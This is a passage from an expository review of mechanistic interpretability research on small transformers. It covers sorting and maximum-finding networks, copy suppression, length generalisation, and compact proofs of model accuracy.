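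The first network could also use the numbers it had already put in order. When Qi and Zhong stopped it from using them, its loss fell from 0.015 to about 0.0003 and it sorted every test list. They suggest that the next-larger-number rule is easy to start learning but hard to adapt to repeats, so it diverts the network from the better method. In support of this, the rule's attention pattern appeared early in training, and equal attention only partly replaced it.

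### Two heads divide the numbers

In *Mech Interp Challenge October* (2023), Callum McDougall gave LessWrong readers a trained sorting network with one layer, two heads and no MLP, and asked them to reverse-engineer it completely and find inputs that would make it fail. His solution appeared a month later in *Mech Interp Challenge November*. Both heads attend to the next larger number and copy it, but one handles numbers from about 28 to 37 and the other handles most of the rest.

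The solution also explains how the network handles three numbers that are close together. If the list contains 20, 21 and 22, a head often attends more from 20 to 22 than from 20 to 21. The OV circuit corrects for this, because attending to a number also slightly raises the logits of numbers just below it and lowers those of numbers just above. Suppose full attention to a number adds 10 to its own logit, adds 3 to the logit of the number below, and subtracts 3 from the logit of the number above. With 45 per cent of the attention on 21 and 55 per cent on 22, the logit of 21 rises by 6.15 and that of 22 by only 4.15, so the network still correctly predicts 21.

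Someone looking only at the attention pattern would therefore expect mistakes that the network doesn't make. The network can make mistakes on lists with large jumps, because such jumps are rare in random training lists.

### Stages of training

In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) studied how this division of labour develops. Their main network has two heads, layer normalisation and no MLP. They trained it with a weight decay of 0.005 on 150,000 lists of ten different numbers from 0 to 50.

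They tracked the loss, the LLC (the measure of complexity described earlier) and a quantity they call circuit rank. The rank of a table is its number of independent rows, and circuit rank is the sum of the ranks of all QK and OV tables. The network's four tables each start with a rank of 48, so circuit rank starts at 192.

| Stage | Loss | LLC | Circuit rank | Numbers the heads copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
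| Initial learning | Falls steeply | Rises rapidly | Constant | Copying starts to form |
| Overlapping heads | Fairly constant | Fairly constant | Constant | Partly the same numbers |
| Vocabulary splitting | Falls again | Falls, then settles | Falls | Separate ranges for each head |

The first stage lasts only about a hundred steps. In the last stage, each head handles one or more unbroken ranges of numbers, as in McDougall's network. During this stage, the loss falls on lists like those in training but not on lists with smaller gaps between neighbouring numbers.

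None of this is grokking, because the network improves on training lists and unseen lists together throughout training, even though the training set contains only a tiny fraction of the roughly 12.8 billion possible sets of ten numbers. The heads divide the numbers among themselves after the network has learned to sort, whereas in grokking the internal changes come before the network succeeds on unseen data.

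The boundaries between stages are partly a matter of judgement. Urdshals and Urdshals placed them by looking for changes in the measures and visible changes in the tables. They note that they would not have counted the stage with overlapping heads as separate if they had relied only on peaks and troughs in the measures. They trained the main network with only three seeds, and the number of ranges varied by up to one across them.

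### Is splitting a simpler solution?

Urdshals and Urdshals interpret splitting as a simplification, because each head has fewer numbers to handle and the LLC falls as the ranges form. The timing doesn't show that splitting causes the fall. The LLC also fell slightly in a network with only one head, where splitting is impossible, as regular stripes formed in the OV table. They also trained a network on sorted lists with neighbours randomly swapped. The heads did not split and the LLC did not fall, which fits their interpretation, but the swaps changed much else about the network.

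Weight decay is not necessary for splitting. Without it, the LLC still dropped substantially between about steps 2,000 and 10,000 as the heads specialised. The tables were noisier and the division less complete, with the clearest ranges below 20. This network also reached the lowest loss of any the researchers trained. They conclude that neural networks may naturally prefer simpler solutions, but that is a broad claim to base on one task.

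Circuit rank is a less reliable guide to useful simplicity. It did not fall in the network without weight decay. In a network with weight decay but no layer normalisation, it fell sharply while accuracy was still only 20 per cent. That network's LLC fell later, when the heads began to split the numbers and performance improved.

### Why the gaps between numbers matter

Ten distinct numbers drawn from 0 to 50 leave out 41 others. These fall into 11 stretches, one before the smallest number drawn, nine between neighbours and one after the largest. The average stretch contains 41/11 numbers, and the gap between neighbours is one more than the number of values skipped, so the mean gap is 52/11, or about 4.7. For twenty numbers it is 52/21, or about 2.5.

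To sort correctly, a head must give the next number a clearly higher score than the one after it. If the scores in a row decrease linearly, the difference between the two scores equals the steepness of the slope times the gap between the numbers. Smaller gaps therefore require steeper slopes. With weights of a given size, a head can make the slope steeper by covering a narrower range, so Urdshals and Urdshals predicted that smaller gaps would lead to more ranges, each narrower.

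Their measurements fit this prediction. As the mean gap grew, the ranges widened and the average slope, adjusted for the overall size of the scores, fell. The product of slope and mean gap stayed nearly constant, rising by only about 13 per cent on their fitted line as the mean gap increased from 2.5 to 18.3. They did not test whether altering the slopes directly changes which gaps a network sorts best.

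The variance of the gaps affects whether the heads split the numbers at all. Urdshals and Urdshals changed this variance by discarding lists with large gaps or building lists from a limited range of gaps.

| Training lists | Mean gap | Variance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten numbers, many large-gap lists removed | 2.0 | 1.6 | One head does the sorting |
| Same method, fewer lists removed | 2.2 | 2.2 | Copy suppression |
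| Same method, fewer still | 2.7 | 3.9 | Splitting |
| Ten numbers, gaps of 2 to 8 | 4.8 | 3.9 | One head does the sorting |
| Ten numbers, gaps of 2 to 12 | 5.1 | 7.6 | Copy suppression |
| Ten numbers, gaps of 2 to 21 | 5.2 | 10.8 | Splitting |
| Ten random numbers | 4.7 | 14.7 | Splitting |
| Twenty random numbers | 2.5 | 3.3 | Splitting |
| Twenty-three random numbers | 2.2 | 2.3 | One head does the sorting |

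When the mean gap is similar, increasing the variance usually moves the outcome from a single active head to copy suppression and then to splitting. No single variance threshold separates these outcomes, since a variance of 3.9 goes with splitting at a mean gap of 2.7 but with a single active head at 4.8. Lists of ten and of twenty-three numbers with almost the same mean gap and variance also led to different results, so the shape of the distribution or the length of the list must matter too. Urdshals and Urdshals expect the thresholds to depend on the strength of weight decay, which they did not vary in these runs.

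### From splitting to copy suppression

In copy suppression, one head copies every number and the other has a negative diagonal in its OV table, so it lowers the logit of whichever number it attends to. The two heads have similar QK tables.

The network trained on lists with a mean gap of 2.2 first went through the same three stages as the main one. Then one head's ranges kept shrinking as the other head took them over. When they could shrink no further, the weaker head's diagonal turned negative across all the numbers. The LLC had been falling and reached its lowest point as this change began.

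Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that these lists are uniform enough for one head to do nearly all the sorting, so weight decay shrinks the other. Below a certain size, the weaker head can no longer dominate any range of numbers, but it can still make a small correction across all of them. On even more uniform lists, weight decay shrinks it to almost nothing. Copy suppression can also appear on ordinary lists when the network has more heads than it needs. In a network with three heads, two split the numbers between them and the third performed copy suppression.

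The change appears to go in only one direction. A network that had split the numbers moved towards copy suppression when training continued on small-gap lists, but a network with copy suppression did not return to splitting when trained on ordinary lists. Urdshals and Urdshals attribute this partly to copy suppression's much lower LLC. That comparison is uncertain because they estimated the two networks' LLCs on different data and with different sampling settings.

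Replacing the suppressing head's output with its average over the dataset left accuracy unchanged but slightly raised the loss. It also raised the entropy, which is higher when a network spreads its probability over more answers. The head therefore makes the network slightly more confident in answers that are already right.

It is less clear how the head does this, because its negative diagonal lowers the logit of the number it attends to. It could still increase confidence by lowering the competitors' logits more than the right answer's, but the similar QK tables suggest that both heads attend mainly to the right answer. Urdshals and Urdshals say that the head raises the correct logits, but they don't show how a negative diagonal produces that effect.

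### The suppressing head in GPT-2

The name comes from *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), which studies L10H7, an attention head in the early OpenAI language model GPT-2 Small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a repeat of "love". L10H7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word "war" more likely.

The head's weights fit this description. For 84.7 per cent of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. In a simplified version of the QK circuit that pairs predicted tokens with earlier ones, a predicted token's highest score is with its own earlier occurrence in 95.7 per cent of cases.

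McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. Copy suppression alone accounted for 76.9 per cent of the head's direct effect on the model's predicted probabilities, averaged over a large sample of web text, but only 45 per cent when they measured the absolute change in loss on each token. It is clearly a major part of what the head does, though its share depends on the measure.

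This mechanism also complicates ablation. If John and Mary go shopping and Mary then hands milk to someone, the model should name John, and three earlier heads copy that name to the output. When McDougall and colleagues removed those heads, later ones partly made up for the loss. Two suppressing heads accounted for 39 per cent of this self-repair, because they no longer had a copied name to suppress. The sorting network can't repair itself this way because its two heads work in parallel in the same layer, so neither receives the other's output.

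Copy suppression also raises confidence in the sorting model but lowers it in GPT-2, where L10H7 increases the entropy of predictions and reduces overconfidence. Most other GPT-2 heads do the reverse. Urdshals and Urdshals propose that copy suppression adjusts confidence to match accuracy in both models. GPT-2 often predicts the wrong word and benefits from lower confidence, whereas a network that always sorts correctly benefits from higher confidence.

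This is plausible, but the two heads being compared have little in common beyond a negative diagonal. L10H7 responds to a prediction made by earlier layers, which the suppressing head in the sorting network cannot do. McDougall and colleagues also do not establish why such heads form. Reducing overconfidence is one of their three hypotheses, and they warn that the effect on confidence may be incidental.

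The network trained on lists with randomly swapped neighbours could test the proposal, because the next number in those lists can't be predicted with certainty. If the proposal is right, a suppressing head should make this network less confident. Its heads did develop opposing OV tables, although their QK tables looked unlike those in the other networks. Urdshals and Urdshals do not report how removing either head changes the network's confidence.

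## Sorting lists with two attention layers

One attention head is enough to sort a short list without repeats, so the task doesn't require a second attention layer. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two attention layers and found that whether a network used the second layer depended on the random seed. All the networks sorted lists of the training length perfectly, but only those that used both layers could also sort much longer lists, an ability known as length generalisation.

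Each network has two layers, each with one attention head and an MLP. In the main experiments, the lists have the same format as in the one-layer experiments and contain 16 different numbers from 1 to 256. The networks have no positional embeddings, because they could not learn embeddings for positions that never occur in training. Each of the 60,000 training steps uses 4,096 new random lists, so almost no list occurs twice.

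### Removing the second attention layer

Gatmiry and colleagues removed the second attention layer from trained networks but kept its MLP. In each network, the share of lists sorted correctly either stayed near 100 per cent or fell to about zero. They call the first kind of network single-stage and the second two-stage. Removing the first attention layer made every network fail. Zhong and colleagues had moved networks between the Clock and Pizza algorithms by changing the architecture, whereas here a different random seed is enough to produce the other kind of network.

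On lists of up to 256 numbers, the two-stage networks remained almost perfect, while the accuracy of the single-stage networks fell.

The head in a single-stage network attends mostly to the next number but also to several larger ones. At length 16, an average of 3.6 numbers each receive more than 4 per cent of its attention. Sometimes a wrong number receives the most attention, yet the network still gives the right answer. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the head collects a few candidates and the MLPs pick the right one, but they did not test this directly.

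### Why longer lists are harder

As in the one-layer experiments, longer lists from the same range have smaller gaps. With $K$ different numbers from 1 to $N$, the average gap is $(N+1)/(K+1)$, and the chance that the next number is exactly one higher is $K/N$.

| Numbers in the list, out of 256 | Average gap | Next number is adjacent | Next three numbers are all consecutive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% | 0.02% |
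| 128 | 2.0 | 50% | 12% |
| 256 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Several close numbers together are harder to sort than a single adjacent pair. A random list of 16 contains about one such pair on average, and the single-stage networks sort these lists perfectly, so a single pair can't be the problem. Suppose a head's attention scores fall by 0.3 for each step above the current number. If the remaining numbers are 15 apart, the next one gets 99 per cent of the attention they receive. If they are consecutive, it gets only 26 per cent, and the MLPs have to recover the right answer from a blend of many candidates.

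Gatmiry and colleagues tested this by giving the networks shuffled runs of consecutive numbers. The single-stage networks could not sort these runs even at short lengths, while the two-stage networks could. This is good evidence for the explanation because it separates crowding from length. Random testing would not have revealed the weakness, because only about 2 in 10²³ random lists of 16 numbers are a complete run, and a training session contains about 250 million lists.

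Single-stage networks handled small gaps better when they were trained on longer lists, which contain more of them. On a list made up entirely of consecutive numbers, single-stage networks trained at length 32 got 89 per cent of the predictions right, and those trained at length 64 got all of them right. But longer training lists also contain fewer large gaps. Every network failed abruptly when gaps exceeded a certain size, and that size was smaller for networks trained on longer lists. Two-stage networks typically handled larger gaps than single-stage networks trained at the same length.

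### Small gaps and large gaps

In two-stage networks, the attention layers tend to handle gaps of different sizes. As the gap to the next number in sorted order widens, the first layer attends less to the unsorted list and more to the separator and the numbers already sorted, none of which can be the answer. This pattern alone doesn't show which layer determines the output.

Ablating the second attention layer provides more direct evidence. Without that layer, most two-stage networks still predicted the next number correctly when it was adjacent, though they failed on almost every complete list. A minority failed on adjacent numbers too. In one analysis, accuracy on adjacent numbers without the layer was near chance when the current number was small and close to perfect only when it was above about 250.

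The researchers then overrode the attention patterns in 23 two-stage networks that sorted 32 numbers from a range of 512. The first attention layer can affect the answer directly, or indirectly by changing where the second layer attends. To isolate the direct effect, they forced the first layer to attend to a chosen number while leaving the second attention layer's input unchanged. In a separate test, they forced the second layer to attend to the chosen number. They counted how often each change made the network output that number.

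At a gap of 1, results for the direct route varied widely between networks, and either change alone was enough in about 20 per cent of cases. At a gap of 20, the direct route had almost no influence. Forcing the second layer's attention worked nearly every time, whatever the gap.

These interventions show that the second layer controls the answer when gaps are large. When gaps are small, the first layer is often sufficient, but the second can still override it.

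The claim that this division of labour causes length generalisation has weaker support. Among two-stage networks trained on lists of only four numbers, those whose first layer attended more to the unsorted list at a gap of 1 tended to sort lists of length 256 better, with a correlation of 0.77. Some other difference between the networks could explain both the attention pattern and the better sorting.

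### An upper bound from the first layer

At average gaps, the second attention layer attends most to the correct number about 99.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 86 per cent for the first. Gatmiry and colleagues think this is because the first layer gives the second an upper bound for its search.

Suppose the current number is 250 and the first layer attends to 280. The first MLP combines information about both numbers, and the second layer computes its query from the result. It gives its highest scores to numbers between 250 and 280. If the list contains 262, the second layer can find it without having to rank every number in the full range correctly.

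To test this, the researchers fixed the current number at 250 and forced the first layer to attend to various larger numbers. The number the second layer favoured was usually between 250 and the forced number. It rose with the forced number but levelled off at about 300. When they split the first layer's attention equally between two, three or four numbers, the favoured number mainly followed the smallest of them.

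They also tested whether the second attention layer relies only on the first MLP's output, by removing its other inputs. In 13 of 15 two-stage networks, accuracy fell by at most 0.05 per cent. The other two, both trained on a range of 1,024 numbers, also relied on other information.

The experiments show that the first layer's attention changes where the second layer attends. The hint may also make the second layer more accurate and help with longer lists, but these are hypotheses. The pattern breaks down when the forced number is very close to the current one, as is usual in very long lists, so Gatmiry and colleagues expect the hint to matter most at intermediate lengths.

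### Two heads in one layer

Two-stage networks have an advantage only when each layer has one head. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads, single-stage networks also sorted long lists. Single-layer networks sorted them with two heads but not with one.

A second attention layer is therefore one way to achieve length generalisation, but not the only one. The hint can't be necessary either, because a head can't receive a hint from another head in the same layer. The successful networks all divide the sorting between at least two heads.

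Gatmiry and colleagues did not analyse how two heads in one layer share the task of sorting. The heads might each handle a different range of numbers, as they did in Urdshals and Urdshals's networks, but dividing the numbers this way did not help those networks with smaller gaps.

Networks also use spare heads more consistently than spare layers. In 20 one-layer networks with two heads, each head was large enough to do the whole task, yet removing either one eliminated most of the accuracy. Four-layer networks with one head per layer needed anywhere from one to four of their attention layers, depending on the seed. Those that needed only the first layer failed on long lists, and all the others succeeded.

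### Steering with the starting weights

A small change to the starting weights can determine which kind of network emerges from training. Gatmiry and colleagues trained networks with 100 random seeds at each of several settings, using lists of 16 numbers from a range of 128. The scale in the table is the typical size of a layer's random starting weights.

| First layer's scale | Second layer's scale | Two-stage networks |
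|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 26% |
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.01 | 0% |

The steered networks still mostly behaved as expected on long lists. When the second layer started too large, some two-stage networks relied on it too heavily and generalised less well.

The researchers set the scales of the starting weights deliberately, so the effect of the scales is causal, but the reason for it is less certain. They suggest that a layer with larger starting weights receives larger corrections and develops structure first. If the first layer solves the task early, the second has little left to learn. This would explain why the second attention layer in single-stage networks almost never attends to the number the network predicts.

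The relative scale of the two layers' starting weights is a more reliable control than their overall scale. When the researchers changed both layers together, very small starting weights produced roughly equal numbers of each kind of network, and large ones produced almost only single-stage networks. Intermediate scales gave erratic results.

Whether a network becomes single-stage or two-stage also depends on the size of the task and of the network. With a range of 64 numbers, nearly all seeds produced single-stage networks, and with a range of 512 most produced two-stage ones. With the range fixed at 256, the share of two-stage networks fell from 100 per cent with 32-dimensional embeddings to zero with 80-dimensional ones. Gatmiry and colleagues conclude that networks use the second layer when the task is hard relative to their capacity. However, a larger range also widens the average gap,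 which might instead explain the effect of changing the range.

### Finding the smallest number

The result reversed when the researchers trained the same architecture to output only the smallest number in a list, with single-stage networks generalising better to longer lists than two-stage ones. The training lists had 16 numbers from a range of 4,096, with repeats allowed.

The two kinds of network again failed on different inputs. Two-stage networks did worse when many numbers were close to the minimum, while single-stage networks did worse when numbers were repeated. Crowding near the minimum is much more common in longer lists. A random list of 16 has, on average, about 0.4 other numbers within 100 of the minimum, while a list of 256 has about 6. Repeats of the second-smallest number remain rare even at length 256, averaging 0.06 extra copies.

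Repeats are difficult because softmax gives every copy its own share of attention. Suppose the minimum has score $a_1$ and each of $n$ copies of the second-smallest number has score $a_2$. The minimum's share, ignoring all other numbers, is

$$\frac{e^{a_1}}{e^{a_1}+n\,e^{a_2}}.$$

For this to exceed one half, $e^{a_1}$ must be greater than $n\,e^{a_2}$. Taking logarithms gives

$$a_1-a_2>\log n.$$

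If the minimum's attention score before the softmax is 3 higher than a competing number's, the minimum gets 95 per cent of the attention when the competing number appears once, about 50 per cent when it appears 20 times and 17 per cent when it appears 100 times.

Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the extra layer helps two-stage networks reach the precision needed to handle repeats. The derivation doesn't explain why these networks still fail on crowded lists, since $n$ different numbers with nearly the same score require the same lead as $n$ copies. The researchers did not analyse the internal mechanism for this task.

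The third task was to make change greedily, by repeatedly subtracting the largest coin that fits. As in sorting, networks that relied more on the second attention layer tended to generalise better, but the relationship was weaker and the networks did not fall into two clear groups.

If simplicity means using fewer attention layers, these results only partly support the common view that training favours simpler solutions and that simpler solutions generalise better. Solutions with fewer layers generalised better in minimum-finding but not in sorting, and in some settings every seed became two-stage although one layer was enough. The better guide to generalisation was which inputs a solution handled badly and whether longer lists contained more of them, but this is harder to use for prediction because someone has to find the weaknesses first. Gatmiry and colleagues did not measure simplicity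 in other ways, such as with the LLC, which might rank the solutions differently.

### Sharper attention and an extra task

Because the required lead grows as $\log n$, one remedy is to make attention sharper as lists get longer. Awasthi and Gupta (2023), in *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting*, multiplied the attention scores by $\beta\log n$, where $n$ is the list length and each layer learns its own $\beta$. If the right number leads by $\delta$ before this change, it leads by $\beta\delta\log n$ afterwards, which is more than $\log n$ for every $n > 1$ if $\beta\delta > 1$.

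The two-layer transformers were trained on lists of up to 20 numbers from 1 to 100, with repeats. Sharper attention raised accuracy from 89 to 99.4 per cent on lists of 50 numbers, and from zero to 45.2 per cent on lists of 100. Larger training sets and deeper networks had not raised accuracy on lists of 100 above 1 per cent.

Their main method, task hinting, trained the network on a simpler task alongside sorting. Given a list and one of its numbers, the network had to name the next number in sorted order. With ordinary softmax, this raised accuracy at length 100 to 52.4 per cent. When a tenth of the training lists also contained extra repeats, accuracy rose to 92.6 per cent, while networks trained on the same lists without the simpler task stayed near zero. Repeats matter a great deal in this test because a random list of 100 numbers from 1 to 100 has only about 63 different values.

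Among the other extra tasks, completing a row of repeated numbers helped only slightly, and finding the rarer of two numbers made length generalisation worse. Awasthi and Gupta propose that an extra task helps when it matches the method the network already tends to learn. In their networks, the residual stream after the second attention layer pointed towards both the current number and the next one, and the final MLP removed the current number. Training on the next-number task made this pattern more reliable on long lists. They did not intervene on the pattern, so this is weaker evidence than the forced-attention experiments.

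Gatmiry and colleagues see a resemblance between Awasthi and Gupta's networks and their own two-stage solution. If they are right, using both layers does not guarantee length generalisation, since Awasthi and Gupta's networks needed help to sort lists of length 100. Repeated values are one likely reason for the difference, because Gatmiry and colleagues excluded them from their sorting task.

### Short programs and blurred attention

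Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed a general rule for when length generalisation happens. They used RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. RASP-L has no loops and allows only simple operations on positions, such as comparing them or moving to the next one. It does not allow finding the middle of an input, because it is hard for a transformer to learn a way of calculating this that works at every length.

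Their conjecture is that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy will probably generalise to longer inputs under three conditions:

- A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
- A simple RASP-L program can express the solution.
- The training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training inputs.

Sorting needs only a one-line program, such as one that takes the smallest of all numbers greater than the current one. Networks whose longest training lists had 35 or more numbers generalised well to lists of 50. Networks also generalised to longer inputs when counting, finding the most common symbol and copying a list without repeats. They did not do so on ordinary addition, parity or copying a list made of two repeated symbols, and Zhou and colleagues could find no simple program for these tasks.

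They also used the conjecture to change how well networks generalise. Labelling the digits and writing the answer in reverse makes the program for addition much shorter. Most networks trained on numbers of more than 40 digits could then add 50-digit numbers, even with the longest possible chains of carries. Having the network write out the count of every symbol before naming the most common one makes the program longer and, as the conjecture predicts, made generalisation worse.

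With the same task and training data, the seed alone could determine whether a sorting network generalised. The two kinds of network therefore complicate the conjecture, but they don't refute it, because it only concerns what is likely. Zhou and colleagues also suggest, as a possible mechanism, that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits their training data. The results are harder to reconcile with this stronger idea. A single-stage network uses only one attention layer, but it can't have learned the one-line program exactly, because that program sorts lists of any length and the network does not.

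The difference is probably in how attention selects numbers. A RASP-L program selects exactly the numbers that meet a condition, however many others there are. Zhou and colleagues allow infinite weights in their definition of a transformer, so that softmax can put all the attention on one position at any list length. A trained network has finite weights, and its attention spreads over more numbers as the list gets longer. At eight times the training length, an average of 8.7 numbers each received more than 4 per cent of the attention in a single-stage network, compared with 3.1 in the first layer of a two-stage network.

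## The maximum of a list: proving that an explanation is right

Every algorithm described so far is a hypothesis about what a network's weights do. The disputes over addition and permutations showed that a wrong or incomplete hypothesis can fit a network's outputs fairly well and pass the usual ablations.

### What the usual tests leave open

Variance explained is an average, so rare inputs hardly affect it. A formula checked only on random lists could get an excellent score and still be wrong about runs of consecutive numbers, where the single-stage sorting networks failed.

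The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the missing part. *CircuitKIT* (2026) compares automated methods for finding circuits, the parts of a network that supposedly produce some behaviour. It compares them on GPT-2 Small's task of naming the person who receives the milk. Three methods found circuits with perfect scores on a test that copies activations between runs. On a test that sets everything outside the circuit to zero, the same circuits scored 0.88, 0.70 and 0.22. The lowest-scoring circuit contained slightly more of the attention heads that researchers had previously identified by hand.

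Such scores can also favour the wrong circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found cases where one method produced two circuits of the same size, and the circuit with the better ablation score did worse on new prompts. In one set of these cases, choosing the circuit by its score lowered performance by an average of about 12 percentage points.

A more demanding test, causal scrubbing, replaces activations with those from other inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis. If only the largest number in a list matters, activations from the list 3, 50, 7, 12 should work just as well in a run on 20, 50, 31, 12. Researchers normally try only a sample of these swaps, so they can miss rare exceptions.

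In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy over all possible inputs, rather than estimating its accuracy from a sample.

### A network that finds the largest number

The researchers trained 151 transformers, each with a different random seed, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one attention head and no MLP. After training on less than 2.5 per cent of the possible lists, the transformers averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy over all of them.

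The head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it, as in the similar network described at the start. Each increase of 1 in a number's value raises its attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies its attention by about 3.4. The head attends from the last position, but the number there has little effect on the scores.

The explanation has small gaps. For numbers below about 7, the OV table does not reliably raise the number's own logit more than any other. This matters mainly for lists that contain only such numbers, which make up about 0.01 per cent of all lists.

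### Fewer cases to check

There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists. A brute-force proof runs the network on each one, which gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network.

The first saving is possible because a head's output is a weighted average of what it extracts from each position. Some lists end in 7 and have one 50 and two smaller numbers in the other three places. There are 3 × 50² = 7,500 such lists, because the 50 can be in any of the three places and each of the two smaller numbers can be anything from 0 to 49.

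Gross and colleagues proved that mixing two different smaller numbers is never worse than repeating the more harmful one. If the network is right on lists with two 12s and on lists with two 30s, it must also be right on 12, 30, 50, 7. The proof therefore needs only 50 checks, one for each value that the two numbers could share. Each check assumes the least favourable order, so it covers every order. Counting the loops in their algorithm gives 178,816 cases across all combinations of largest and last number.

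This step doesn't depend on the head attending more to larger numbers. It would be valid for any network of the same design, including one that had learned nothing.

The second saving does use that preference. The number 50 gets about 140 times as much attention as 46, so if the other numbers are 46 or lower, it hardly matters which ones they are. The proof can replace them with an imaginary worst case that draws as much attention, and does as much harm to the right answer, as any of them. If the network passes this one check, it is right on all 3 × 47² = 6,627 lists of this kind. One check thus replaces 50, and the total falls to at most 6,301.

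The remaining 873 lists contain a 47, 48 or 49. They count as wrong in the short proof, even though the network probably gets nearly all of them right. Counting every unproven list as a failure makes the result a lower bound.

### Shorter proofs, weaker guarantees

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies: brute force, the weighted-average proof and 100 variants that use more of the explanation. The table shows some of them, with guarantees averaged over the 151 networks.

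| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Attention as a weighted average | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Preference for larger numbers as well | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Same, with a separate worst case for each part | 2 million | 34.9% |
| No multiplying out of the attention matrices | 2 million | 31.6% |

The number of operations falls faster than the number of cases because the shorter proofs multiply the weight matrices once and then look up the results. The opposite extreme from brute force is a proof with no computation, which guarantees only that accuracy is at least 0 per cent.

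The fourth row shows how much careless worst-case estimates can weaken the guarantee. Suppose one part of a network adds between 0 and 10 to a wrong answer's score, depending on the last number in the list, and another part always subtracts the same amount. The total effect is zero. Taking the worst case for each part separately gives 10, because it assumes two different last numbers at once. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving the average effect of one part into the calculation for the other, which doubled the guarantee with almost no extra computation.

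The reduction in computation is much larger for longer lists. For lists of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training the language model GPT-3. The weighted-average proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an average of 88.4 per cent accuracy, compared with about 99.5 per cent estimated from samples.

Brute force gives the best guarantee without any understanding, so a guarantee can be used to judge an explanation only when the length of the proof is also taken into account. Some of the short proofs replace the QK table with a single pattern of scores that rise with the attended number. Under these proofs, networks whose tables were closer to that pattern tended to have better guarantees. In the clearest case, closeness accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation in guarantees between networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method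 as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity.

A strong guarantee from a short proof is good evidence for an explanation, because such a proof is hard to write without describing real structure in the weights. A weak guarantee is ambiguous because either the explanation or the proof may be at fault, as with Wu and colleagues' permutation networks. The proof of the 95.3 per cent guarantee does not use the preference for larger numbers, so it provides little evidence about that preference.

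### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle was noise in the weights. The QK table is a product of four matrices, and Gross and colleagues split each matrix into its strongest patterns and a remainder that looked random. In the network they studied most closely, the product of the remainders changed the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. The attention scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 7, so the noise is nearly harmless.

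But finding the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying the matrices, which a shorter proof has to avoid. It therefore has to allow for the worst case, in which each output points in the direction that the next matrix stretches most. The four remainders can stretch a vector by factors of at most about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, so in that case the total factor would be about 30 and the error could reach 43, equivalent to about six steps between neighbouring numbers.

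A way of measuring the matrices that takes less computation allows for an error of up to 2,732, which is far larger than the difference in score between 0 and 63. A better method that takes a similar amount of computation reduces this to 97, about the difference in score between numbers 14 apart. The proof then covers only lists whose largest number is at least 14 above the others, which is about 40 per cent of all lists.

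All this noise comes from a single attention head. A large language model has many layers of heads and neurons, and a worst-case proof has to allow for all their errors adding up, even if in practice they mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, an explanation of a large model could be correct in every important respect and still not lead to a useful guarantee.

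They also argue that proofs are hard to find because networks are hard to understand. This is hard to reconcile with their speculation, because if the noise has no short explanation, better understanding will not remove the problem. As a remedy, they suggest reasoning about how errors typically combine instead of how they combine in the worst case, which would give up the certainty that distinguishes a proof from a test.

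Gross and colleagues also could not shorten the part of the proof that deals with the OV circuit, and their proofs led to no qualitatively new insight into the networks. They left MLPs and layer normalisation to later work.

### Networks with a known program

Another approach is to build a network whose algorithm is known in advance. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights without training. The programs are written in RASP, the language on which Zhou and colleagues based RASP-L. The compiler turns operations that combine information from different positions into attention heads, and operations on a single position into MLPs.

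One of their programs sorts a list without repeats by counting how many numbers are smaller than each one. For the list 8, 3, 5, the counts are 2, 0 and 1, which are the numbers' places in the sorted list, counting from 0. For each number, a head attends equally to all the smaller numbers and to a token at the start. Two numbers are smaller than 8, so the start token gets a third of the attention, and the MLP converts 1/3 into 2. A second attention layer then moves each number to its place.

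Researchers can run an interpretability method on such a network and compare its output with the program. A method that fails on a compiled network is unlikely to be reliable on a trained one. Success is weaker evidence, because compiled networks are unusually tidy, with separate directions in the residual stream for each variable, and a method might work only because of this. Lindner and colleagues therefore call such tests "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". The tests also assess only the method, so they can't establish whether a particular explanation of a trained network is right.

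To make the compiled networks more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a matrix that squeezed the residual stream into fewer dimensions, leaving all other weights unchanged. They trained the matrix to make the compressed network match the original's output at every layer as well as its final answer. The compressed sorting network was almost perfectly accurate, but the average similarity between the two networks' layer outputs was only about 0.8, where 1 means the outputs point in the same direction.

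The two networks differed in how they stored each number's target place. The compiled network has a separate slot for each possible place, while the compressed one apparently used the size of a single value. The compressed network may well still follow the program's steps, but a researcher who relied on accuracy would not have noticed the change in storage.

### Turning trained networks into programs

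In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite direction, from trained networks to programs. They trained small transformers on algorithmic tasks and formal-language tasks, such as matching brackets. Their version of RASP uses softmax, so it can represent attention spread over several positions.

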